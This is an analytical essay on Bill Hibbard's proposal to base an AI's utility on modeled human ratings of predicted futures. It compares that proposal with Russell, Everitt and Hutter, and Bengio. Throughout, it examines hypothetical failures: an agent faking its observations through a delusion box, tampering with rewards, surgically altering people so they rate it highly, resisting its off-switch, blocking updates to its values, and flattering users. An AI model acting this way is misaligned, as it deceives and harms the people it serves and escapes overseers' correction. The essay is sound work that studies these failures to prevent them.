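# Bill Hibbard's Proposal to Base an AI's Utility on Modeled Human Evaluations of Predicted Futures

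## Hibbard's proposal and how its agent learns a model of people

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has proposed a design for a very capable artificial agent whose goals come from human judgments of possible futures, so nobody has to write down a list of human values. The agent starts from a learned model of the world, which includes a model of each person in it. It predicts the futures its possible actions would lead to, shows them to the modeled people, asks each for a rating between 0 and 1, and takes the action with the highest expected combined rating over time. The design uses simulated people because there are far too many futures for real people to look at.

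MIRI's 2015 interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes Hibbard as an emeritus senior scientist at Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and the principal author of several scientific visualization systems. His visualization background shows in the design, in which modeled people explore a future interactively before they rate it. He proposed the idea in a short paper for AGI-12, the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. The Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group now called MIRI, gave it a prize for the best safety paper at the conference. Hibbard expanded the argument in a self-published book, whose first edition is dated November 2015. He later said the AGI-12 paper "has since been largely forgotten".

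### The agent and its utility function

The framework comes from Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI, which treats an agent and its environment as two parties taking turns. Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent sends an action a_t from a finite set A and receives an observation o_t from a finite set O. The interaction history is the whole sequence so far, h = (a_1, o_1, ..., a_t, o_t). A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and a model of the environment supplies ρ(o | ha), the probability of observing o if the agent does a after history h. With these pieces Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, defines the value v of a history through two equations that call on each other:

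v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first equation defines the value of a history as its current utility plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The second defines the value of an action as the probability-weighted average value of the histories it might lead to. Applying the two in turn produces a branching tree of futures, which Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, compares to a giant chess game. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha). The discount makes remote branches count for less and keeps the total finite. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences keep most of their weight.

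The agent is motivated only by u, so it matters whether u can express what people care about. Hibbard thinks a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that preferences do not run in a circle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can represent preferences among gambles exactly when they meet these two conditions and two more, continuity and independence. Hibbard argues that the first two are enough, because there are only countably many finite histories, and any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set can be expressed as numbers. Taking expected values then extends the numbers to gambles, and the other two conditions hold automatically. A utility function can also express moral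 rules by scoring each history on how many rules the agent breaks in it and how badly.

A ranking of outcomes does not settle how an agent should act under uncertainty, because many sets of numbers fit the same ranking but imply different choices between gambles. Completeness is the more contested premise. Hibbard defends it by pointing out that an agent that neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is indifferent between them cannot decide. But such an agent might ask someone, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incomplete preferences as necessary for safety. Hibbard concedes in the 2012 paper that human values do not meet the preconditions for a utility function. His argument shows that an agent choosing entirely by itself needs a complete ranking, but not that people have one to give it. The design avoids this difficulty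 by always requesting a number.

### Learning one program from a history

Hutter's ideal agent models the world with every program that could have produced its observations, giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry this out, because no general method can tell which programs will ever finish running. Hibbard gives up some generality to escape the problem. He restricts the candidates to finite stochastic programs, meaning programs with a fixed limit on memory and a source of random numbers. He argues that nothing important is lost, since physicists put a finite bound on the information in the observable universe. And he keeps only one program, the most probable explanation of the history:

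λ(h) = the program q that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and ρ(q) is the probability the agent gives to q before any observations. By Bayes' theorem, their product is proportional to the probability of q given the history, so maximizing one maximizes the other. In the 2012 paper, ρ(q) is 4 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit divides ρ(q) by four, so the agent chooses a longer program over a shorter one only if it makes the history likely enough to offset the lower ρ(q).

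In a small example from Hibbard, a program has no memory, ignores the agent's actions, and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, then P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The book adds a second program with two hidden states, which can produce the same observations by two routes, one with probability 0.024 and the other with probability 0.2, for a total of 0.224. Each route is an internal state history, written z, which is one possible sequence of values for the model's hidden variables. The second program makes the observations 1.75 times as probable, but if it is even one bit longer, the prior more than cancels this gain. Three observations are too few to justify believing in hidden states. In a model of the real world, with a vastly longer history, the hidden variables would include whatever in the program represents people's minds.

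The search for λ(h) is finite. For any history, there is a program that stores the observations in a table and outputs them in order. This program reproduces the history with probability 1, so if it is n bits long, its score is 1 × 4^(−n). Any longer program has a smaller prior and can't give the history a probability above 1, so its score must be lower. The agent therefore only needs to check programs of n bits or fewer.

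The search is finite but far from practical. As Hibbard acknowledges, the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with the length of the history. Storing a thousand bits of patternless observation takes a table of at least roughly a thousand bits, so there would be more than 10^300 programs to check, and a thousand bits is very little data about humanity. Hibbard offers the definition as something to reason about, and he says in the MIRI interview that any practical version would have to approximate it.

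The most probable program may also not be the true one. A random process can produce a misleading stretch of history and then move to states from which it never returns, so later observations may never correct the mistake. Hibbard shows that the chance of finding the true program therefore need not approach certainty, even as the history grows without limit. He also gives conditions under which the agent eventually rejects a particular wrong program.

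### The circle, and the two stages

Hibbard's agent learns people's values rather than relying on people to state them. He bases this choice on a survey of the psychology literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. In one experiment they describe, men chose the face they preferred from two photographs, and the researchers sometimes handed back the photograph the subject had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had chosen it.

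Hibbard's alternative rests on an analogy with machine translation. Programs built on rules written by expert linguists translated poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. Values may also be easier to learn from examples than to state as rules. The later success of language models makes the language side of the analogy look stronger than it did in 2012. The values side is weaker because a translation can be compared with one by a competent human, but nobody has a reference answer for how a given person would rate a future that has never happened.

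The plan faces what Hibbard calls a chicken-and-egg problem, because only a powerful AI can learn human values accurately, but making such an AI safe requires knowing those values.

Hibbard avoids this problem by splitting the agent in two. The first-stage agent (π6 in the paper, π_model in the book) has only the learning equation, with no equations for valuing futures or choosing actions. It observes for a period its designers set and then reports the learned model, λ(h). A history in which no AI ever acts would contain little information about how people respond to one, so other AI systems, which Hibbard calls surrogates, supply the actions. Each of these many separate agents converses with a single person in words and images while the first-stage agent watches. When the model is ready, the second-stage agent (πm in the paper, π_act in the book) acts in the world, using a utility function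 computed from the model. Because the model has learned how people respond to the surrogates' conversations, the second-stage agent can also question the modeled people through the same channel.

Hibbard proves that the first-stage agent will report its model accurately and take no other, unintended action. The proof treats P(h | q) · ρ(q) as the agent's implicit utility function and the report as its only implicit action. The history is complete before the agent computes anything, so a false report could not change it or raise the score. The agent can maximize the score only by finding and reporting the best program. The history might well contain enough information to predict what people will do with the model, but the agent makes no predictions, so it cannot choose its report to bring about a particular outcome. Hibbard remarks that the result may look obvious but is worth proving because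 unintended behavior is subtle.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is sound for the agent as defined, but "accurately" here means that the agent reports the best-scoring program, which, as noted above, may not be the true one. This matters more than it would for a weather model because the second-stage agent gets both its motivation and its forecasts from this program.

Most of the risk comes from the surrogates, which the proof does not cover. The 2012 paper specifies that they are "safe, human-level" agents but doesn't explain why they would be safe. Hibbard's standard example of a dangerous system is Omniscience, an imagined corporate AI that talks to everyone through personal electronic companions, builds a detailed model of society, and uses it to steer public opinion. In the book, he argues that a surrogate cannot pose the same threat because it talks to only one person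 and to no other surrogate, so it never develops a model of society.

This argument is weak. An AI that converses at a human level has to know a great deal about society, because society is much of what people talk about, and the systems that now converse this well learned to do so from an enormous amount of text by other people. An AI can also harm one person without having a model of everyone. Bengio and his co-authors, whose work is discussed below, cite chatbot flattery that encourages vulnerable users in dangerous beliefs and plans, which happens in the one-to-one setting Hibbard counts as safe. Keeping the surrogates separate also doesn't protect against flaws they share. If they all have the same design and the same tendency to flatter, they will push their people in the same direction without communicating, and the first-stage agent will then learn a model of people who have been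 flattered for years. The two-stage design makes the proposal less circular, because it calls for safe AI of human ability where the original problem called for something much stronger, but it still needs safe AI to begin with.

The proof is also limited to an agent that finds the exact maximum, which no real machine could do. A real first-stage agent would come from a training process that stops short of that maximum, and the proof does not cover the programs such a process might produce.

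Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have addressed this gap in two papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a formal safety argument for its predictor. They train it on a fixed dataset and require that no training signal depend on what happens once people use its predictions, a condition they call consequence-invariance. This condition plays the same role as the completed history in Hibbard's proof, but it applies to the whole training process. They then show that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and C measures how far training can increase that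 share. They prove this bound but argue, rather than prove, that C and R are both small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few random predictors do and nothing in training rewards.

The two designs also differ when two theories fit the data equally well. The Scientist AI averages over both (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*), while Hibbard's agent keeps one. The Scientist AI must also forecast the effects of its own answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting these forecasts right during training remains an open problem. Hibbard's first-stage agent avoids this problem only by leaving all forecasting to the second-stage agent. Neither design comes with a guarantee for the part that acts. Bengio and colleagues' result does not cover agents built on top of their predictor, and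 Hibbard says he cannot prove that the second-stage agent avoids all unintended behavior.

### The comparison with Russell

*Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes three principles for beneficial machines. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compared his 2012 design with each principle and called the agreement "a form of vindication". His agent maximizes a sum of modeled human ratings. It starts without a model of human preferences and learns one from its interactions with people. He also noted smaller similarities, such as Russell's suggestion that people might watch films of possible future lives and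 say which they prefer. He acknowledged as a weakness that the 2012 paper did not cite existing research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behavior.

Hibbard's proposal matches Russell's first and third principles well, but it matches the principle about uncertainty much less closely. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty about an objective makes no difference if no further evidence can arrive, because the machine can average the possible objectives and act as if it were sure. Uncertainty matters when people keep providing information about their preferences while the machine is running.

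*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a robot that is uncertain about a plan's value differs from one that treats the average as certain. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 6, because a rational human will block the plan only when it is bad. If the robot instead treats the average value of 2 as a known fact, it gains nothing by waiting, and waiting lowers the expected value if the human might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with humans of limited rationality,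 the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hibbard's second-stage agent looks much like the robot that has taken the average. Russell advises giving some probability to every logically possible preference, and Hibbard answers that his agent does so "using Bayesian logic". This is true of the prior, which covers every program, but once the agent has picked λ(h), it predicts with that program alone. Some uncertainty remains because the chosen program is probabilistic and may allow several hidden states for the same person. But when the agent plans, it weights those possibilities using only the history up to the present and averages over them. A real person who shouts "stop" can still tell it something about the world, for instance that there is a child behind the truck, but nothing the person does later in the plan can show it that it has misjudged what the person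 wants.

The agent also has a second source of human opinions in its modeled people, who are always available and cannot switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists, among the conditions for deference in the off-switch game, that the agent has no other source of the information the human provides. If it has one, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide afterwards.

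Most people would presumably give a low rating to a future in which a machine ignores their orders to stop, and if the modeled people do the same, the agent has a reason to obey. But that reason depends on the model being accurate, and people most need to stop the agent when the model is wrong. Hibbard also has the agent relearn its model periodically, perhaps at every time step, so a real person's objection enters the history and can change the next model. However, the agent does not account for that change when it plans, so the prospect of later correction gives it no reason to leave people able to correct it.

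## First case: an agent that can fake its own observations

Relearning the model helps only if the history it is learned from is genuine, and a capable agent may be able to fake part of that history. It could hang a picture in front of its camera or alter the software that carries the camera's signal. If its utility depends on what it observes, faking the observations may be an easier way to get a high score than doing its job. Hibbard's defense against this self-delusion is to compute utility from the learned model of the world. He developed this defense before he proposed the human ratings, which depend on it.

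### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the problem mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box sits between the agent and the world and can change each observation before the agent receives it. The agent supplies the box's program as part of its action. Until it does, the box passes observations through unchanged.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is simply the latest reward. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether this pays depends on P, the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄, the average reward it expects from honest work:

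value of using the box: at least P × 1

value of not using it: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The agent is certain to prefer the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.70, the expected reward is at least 0.70 from the box and at most 0.72 from honest work. At P = 0.75, these bounds are 0.75 and 0.70. This calculation favors honest work by assuming that it would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. If it earns 0.6 there too, the agent switches by P = 0.6. A higher average reward for honest work delays the switch, but an agent that explores can test the box and bring P as close to 1 as it needs, so it eventually switches for any average below 1.

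Other goals fail in the same way. An agent whose goal is to receive certain observations can have the box produce them, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can have the box make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, since it learns little from a program it wrote itself, so they suggest building that kind. Hibbard wants a defense that works for whatever goals designers choose, and he points out that a knowledge-seeking agent could still do harm in pursuit of knowledge.

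A deluded agent can still be harmful. The reward-seeking agent needs to fake only the reward, so it can keep receiving accurate information about everything else. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program, they find, in a simplified case, that the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its own code intact, because it can give itself full reward as long as its code survives.

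The name wireheading comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centers of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to wireheading for agents that receive rewards and a natural extension of wireheading for agents that do not.

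### Utility computed from the model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) illustrates his alternative with the example of his dogs. While writing, he could neither see nor hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from his mental model of the house that they were reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are doing.

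The agent's version of this is a model-based utility function. Let q be the program the agent has learned, and let h be a possible future history:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The agent scores each internal state history z with u_q, multiplies the score by the probability of z given h, and adds up the results. In Hibbard's example, the score is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to Smith being healthy, the utility is 0.7.

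The history has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose a monitor reports Smith's health correctly nine times in ten, and it now reads "healthy". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that Smith is healthy rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. If the agent wrote that reading itself, the monitor would have read "healthy" whether Smith was well or not, so the reading is no evidence and the probability stays at 0.7. The reading is the same in both cases, so the agent can tell them apart only from the record of its actions. Hibbard's result therefore does not contradict Ring and Orseau's, which concerns utility functions that use observations alone.

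### Two worked examples

Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They change at every step by these rules:

s_t = r_(t−1) xor v_(t−1) with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01

r_t = s_(t−1)

v_t = r_(t−1)

The operation xor gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has two sensors, which normally show s and v, and neither shows r. One of the agent's actions overwrites both sensors with values of its own choosing, so this action acts as a small delusion box. The agent also names a value, true or false, at each step. Its utility is 1 if that value matches "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

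The designers write that description before the agent has learned anything, so the agent must first discover that a third variable exists. During a training period, it sees the two sensors run through a sequence of seven readings, with occasional breaks. The sensors are true-or-false variables with only four combinations between them, too few to distinguish seven steps. When the agent overwrites the sensors for a while and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been, so something outside the sensors must be storing the position in the sequence. Hibbard used a short program to check 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the simplest possible form, and only the true rules fit. The description in the utility function then identifies the model's version of r.

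Suppose the agent now permanently overwrites its sensors. Its utility depends on r, so no reading it writes can raise it. The agent also stops seeing the occasional random flips of s, so it loses track of r and in the long run matches it only half the time. It would do much better by leaving its sensors alone, so it has no reason to use the box.

In the book, Hibbard puts the honest agent's accuracy at 0.99, but under his own rules it is 1. The variable r takes the value that s had one step earlier, and an honest sensor showed that value before the agent chose. The 0.99 figure is correct for an agent that has just faked one reading and must work out the missing value from earlier ones. If the agent keeps faking, its accuracy is 0.99 for two steps, about 0.98 on the next, and then declines toward 0.5. The correction slightly strengthens Hibbard's conclusion, since the agent gives up a perfect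 score by faking.

In the second example, the agent can see the variable that matters but has to predict it. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random, and the agent scores 1 when its previous action matches the current value. Hibbard reasons that the agent can be sure on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, which gives (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that fakes its sensor gets 0.5. The 0.875 assumes a prediction one step ahead. In Hibbard's framework, the agent acts before it receives that step's observation, so it has to predict two steps ahead and averages 0.75, which is still more than it would get by faking.

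### What the examples leave open

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. His general explanation is that an agent raises its utility by sharpening the probabilities in the sum, and it has to keep observing to do that. This is true of the examples, where the agent scores by guessing correctly, but not of every model-based utility function. If John Smith has a 0.7 probability of being healthy, a conclusive test will raise the utility to 1 with probability 0.7 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.3, so the expected utility is 0.7 with or without the test. The test raises expected utility only if its result could change what the agent does, for instance by leading it to call a doctor.

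A safer statement is that the agent gains nothing by faking its observations and loses whatever the real information was worth. Sometimes that information is worth nothing. Hibbard accepts that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on observing. He answers that the real universe is fundamentally random. But some parts of it are predictable enough that watching them would be worth very little, and the agent might switch off a camera just to save a little energy.

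The defense also works only if the specification matches something in the learned model. In the first example, the specification would have failed if the agent had found no unseen variable, or two of them. Hibbard says designers who know nothing about an environment cannot write a model-based utility function for it. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world, where they could identify a person by name, description and photographs.

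All of this also depends on the agent's model being right about the sensors. If the agent wrongly believes that changing the monitor's reading makes Smith healthy, it will change the reading and count this as a success. Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. This is partly fair, but the mistake about the monitor is harder to detect than the one about the pistol, which is obvious the first time anyone acts on it. Changing the monitor produces healthy readings that seem to confirm the agent's mistaken belief.

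### Everitt and Hutter's assessment

The computer scientist Tom Everitt and Hutter, whose framework Hibbard uses, largely accept the defense. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they write that Hibbard "argues convincingly" that such an agent does not wirehead, and in an appendix they turn his argument into a short theorem. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, meaning whatever the agent has done to its reward signal. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the delusion does not affect utility, so the agent gains nothing from it.

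The condition is essential because a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still reward faking, since the delusion is itself part of that state. Everitt and Hutter's example is a function equal to the reward signal after the delusion has altered it. This function is highest when the agent has fixed the signal at 1. Hibbard's definition allows such a function, since u_q may depend on the observations in h as well as on the hidden variables in z. The protection therefore comes from choosing a function that depends on the world beyond the sensors rather than on their readings, and the model-based form alone does not guarantee it.

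In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter report Hibbard's private comment that his model-based utility functions are "different in spirit" from their functions of the inner state. They answer that a similar argument seems to work for both. But their theorem covers a single action, after which the agent has no further use for information, and it shows only that faking observations brings no gain. Hibbard's examples run over many steps and show that faking can bring a loss. His result is more reassuring where it applies, because an agent that merely gains nothing from faking might still do it by accident or for an unrelated reason.

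Everitt and Hutter's main objection is that somebody has to write the utility function by hand. This is hard when the goal is as vague as making people happy, and harder still when the function's input is an internal representation of the world that the designers cannot read, as with a neural network. They propose an agent that learns its utility function from rewards and may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe are as probable as its beliefs about the true utility function imply. Rigging a sensor to report a win makes that report certain, while the agent may be far from certain that the position is a win, so the rule forbids the action without anyone having to list the forms of tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove this for one action and one reward, and leave longer sequences to later work.

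### Ratings in place of a hand-written function

Hibbard addresses much of this objection by using human ratings. Nobody has to define happiness, because the modeled people judge each future. The designers still have to list the people whose ratings count and decide how to combine the ratings, but these are much smaller tasks. The ratings also help with the unreadable representation, because the agent can ask the modeled people for their opinions without the designers having to decode the hidden variables that represent them.

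In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat Hibbard's idea as a reward computed from the agent's beliefs and use causal diagrams to find when it removes the motive to tamper with observations. They conclude that it works only if the reward function can correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. If the function gives the wrong result for some beliefs, the agent can get reward by bringing itself to hold those beliefs. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, because otherwise its beliefs won't contain that information.

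In the first worked example, the utility function takes r directly from the model, with no interpretation step that could go wrong. The ratings do involve such a step. In the procedure Hibbard describes in the AGI-12 paper, the agent builds an interactive visualization from the observations its model predicts, and a modeled person explores it. Suppose that in one possible future the agent has put screens showing a thriving city in front of all its cameras. The visualization may then show the thriving city, and the modeled person may give it a high rating. That rating would be wrong even if the agent's model represented the screens correctly, because the person sees only the visualization and not the model's hidden variables.

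Letting the person explore helps if they can look behind the screens. The designers could also draw the picture directly from the hidden variables, but then they would have to know what those variables mean, which is the difficulty Everitt and Hutter raised. So the ratings remove most of the need to write down values by hand, but they can bring back the problem of faked observations that the model-based function was meant to solve.

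Everitt and colleagues identify another risk, which arises when the agent's model changes. One model might store 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to prevent updates to its model. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no such reason, provided that its reward function is fixed and its model has no direct effect on the world. Hibbard's planning equations describe the second kind of agent, because they value every future with the current program. But he warns in the book that an agent might calculate that removing the updates would serve its current utility function.

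### Tampering by trained agents

All these arguments are about agents that find the best available plan. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied agents that learned by trial and error to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned a reward for finishing and smaller ones for relieving artificial needs, and some could also reset those needs directly, without doing anything useful. In the main experiments, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in only 2 of 80 with it.

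This behavior did not maximize the agents' training reward, since Metoyer calculated that the best plan would use the reset once or twice and still finish the task. The experiment is relevant to Hibbard's problem because it suggests that removing the incentive to tamper may not be enough to stop a trained agent from tampering. It does not test his defense, which computes utility from a learned model of the world, because these agents learned from a reward signal they could alter.

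## Second case: an agent that can change the people who rate its work

An agent whose utility comes from human ratings can raise that utility by changing the people who give the ratings. Computing utility from a model of the world does not prevent this, because the change is real and an accurate model will include it. Hibbard first encountered this problem in his own earlier proposal.

### The 2001 proposal

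In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines to feel "unconditional love for all humans" instead of obeying rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A clever machine might find loopholes in such rules. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognition permanently into more powerful machines as the source of their rewards. Hibbard saw that rewarding high average happiness might lead a machine to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He did not discuss a machine that alters people so that they look happy.

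Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, used the proposal as an example of how AI design can go wrong. In *Magical Categories*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that pictures of smiling people don't settle whether a microscopic smiley face counts as a smile, and that a machine that counted such faces as smiles might fill the galaxy with them. He then supposes that the machine recognizes smiles exactly as Hibbard would. It would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful enough it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

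In the mailing-list reply *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) thought it inconsistent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell them apart, but said this does not determine which it will count as a good example. Hibbard answered that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn the human consensus. He also withdrew the idea of permanently fixed recognition and said the machine should keep relearning it.

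This is a fair answer about smiley faces, but it doesn't address the permanent smiles, since a person whose face has been wired into a smile is still human. In the book, Hibbard concedes that his 2001 proposal could lead an AI to alter people "to increase their expressions of happiness". He credits the general worry to Hutter, who wrote that an AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them, and to Daniel Dewey, who made a similar argument about reinforcement learning in 2011.

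### How a modeled person rates a future

The later design asks people for a number, so it does not have to interpret their faces. In the first version of the procedure, the agent takes a possible future z′ and adds one more action, which asks a modeled person to rate their recent experience. It then runs the model forward until the person answers or a time limit passes. The model is probabilistic, so different runs z″ can produce different answers w(z″), and the agent averages them:

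rating = [sum of P(z″ | z′) · w(z″)] / [sum of P(z″ | z′)]

Both sums cover only the runs that produce an answer. Suppose the person answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.3, and gives no answer with probability 0.1. The rating is (0.48 + 0.15)/0.9 = 0.7. Without the division, the rating would be 0.63, because a missing answer would count as a rating of 0.

Leaving out the silent runs is reasonable if the silence has nothing to do with the future being rated. But a person might fail to answer because the agent's plan has left them unconscious or too distressed to speak, and then the formula excludes the worst outcomes. Hibbard has parents or guardians answer for children too young to do so, but this does not help with an adult who has been harmed.

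The larger flaw is that the person answering lives in the future the agent has created. Hibbard's example is an AI that earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that he rewards it whether it helps or not. Suppose the altered man would rate his life at 1.0, while the man as he is now would rate that future at 0.05. He would rate honest help at 0.7, altered or not. If the future man does the rating, surgery scores higher than honest help, 1.0 to 0.7.

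A patient agent would give up utility in the short term to change its raters. With a discount γ of 0.99, a rating of 0.7 at every step adds up to 70, and a rating of 1.0 adds up to 100. The agent would accept 35 steps with no utility while it prepared the operation, because its total would still be higher than 70. The high γ that Hibbard wants therefore makes a lasting change to the raters more attractive.

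### Asking the present person

Hibbard's solution is to have the man as he is now rate the future, so surgery gets 0.05 and honest help gets 0.7. The agent needs two copies of its model, one stopped at the present and the other at the end of the imagined future. The modeled present person steers the visualization, and the agent uses the second copy's predictions to produce the next images and sounds, until the person gives a rating. If the history leaves the person's present state of mind uncertain, the agent repeats the procedure for each possible state and takes a weighted average of the ratings.

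The three-argument utility function expresses the change:

u(h_m, h_x, h′)

The agent learns its model from the history h_m, takes people's values as they stand at the end of h_x, and uses those values to rate the future h′. The flawed version sets h_x equal to h′. The corrected version uses h_m instead, which ends before the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can't change the values used to rate that action. This also avoids the problem of silent runs, because the ratings no longer depend on answers from people the plan would leave unconscious.

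This removes one reason to alter people, but it doesn't forbid altering them. The agent may still have a reason to make people docile if that would make the streets safer and the present raters would notice the safer streets but not the docility. The surgery gets 0.05 only if the man finds out about it during his visit.

### What a short visit can miss

Hibbard acknowledges in the 2012 paper that the modeled person sees the future without living in it. The visit covers only a short interval, but the agent adds up ratings for every step of a future, so harms that take years to appear still count. With γ at 0.99, a plan that people would rate at 0.9 for ten steps and 0.1 forever after is worth about 18, while a plan they would always rate at 0.6 is worth 60.

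Short visits are a more serious problem for harms that a visitor would not notice at any step. A visitor to a police state may see clean streets and polite residents, while someone who lived there would know which subjects people avoid. In Hibbard's definition, the visitor controls the view but does not question the residents, whose answers would be unreliable if the agent had altered them. So the designer has to choose between a rater who has lived in the future but whom the agent may have changed, and an unchanged rater who sees that future only briefly.

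Optimization makes these mistakes more harmful. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 plans, each worth 0.5, and the ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest rating will be about 0.82 on average. The agent will choose that plan because of its error, and searching through more plans makes the expected error larger. This happens even if the visualization software is fixed and the agent never tries to deceive anyone.

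Hibbard defends the design by arguing that people in the aggregate will give low ratings to catastrophes they visualize. In the 2012 paper, he argues that nearly everyone would rate human extinction close to the minimum, so the agent will not cause it. This is plausible for extinction, which people could hardly miss in an accurate visualization. The argument is weaker for losses of freedom or privacy. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of their independent mistakes, but a misleading visualization can bias all their ratings in the same direction.

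### Why the agent may resist new values

Fixing the raters at one date creates another problem, because people change. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the agent periodically replace the old raters with people as they are by then.

Suppose people today would give 0.8 to a future with animal farming and 0.5 to one without it, while their grandchildren will give 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that keeps updating its model of people's ratings will eventually end farming. By today's ratings, that lowers utility from 0.8 to 0.5, so the agent has a reason to prevent the update. Today's people might object to a machine that had frozen its own values, but this removes the agent's reason only if they would notice the freezing and mind it enough to lower their rating of that future by more than 0.3.

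Hibbard had already proved that an ideal agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function. In the proof, the agent's policy π selects both an action and the policy it will use next:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

Here a′ is the action and π′ is the next policy. The agent uses the same u to evaluate every future, whatever its later policies are. The best policy already makes the best available choice after every possible observation. No other policy can do better after any of them, so switching is never strictly better than keeping the best policy. The proof assumes that the agent can compute all of this exactly, that the environment affects the agent only through observations, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

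Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this shows only that one of the best policies does not modify itself, and another might score equally well and still do so. They prove a stronger result for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge the future by their current utility function. If such an agent behaves optimally, every policy it can adopt will keep choosing actions that are best by the original function. They contrast this with an agent that judges each future by whatever utility function it will have then. A chess program of that kind could set its utility to 1 for every position, which would leave it no incentive to win.

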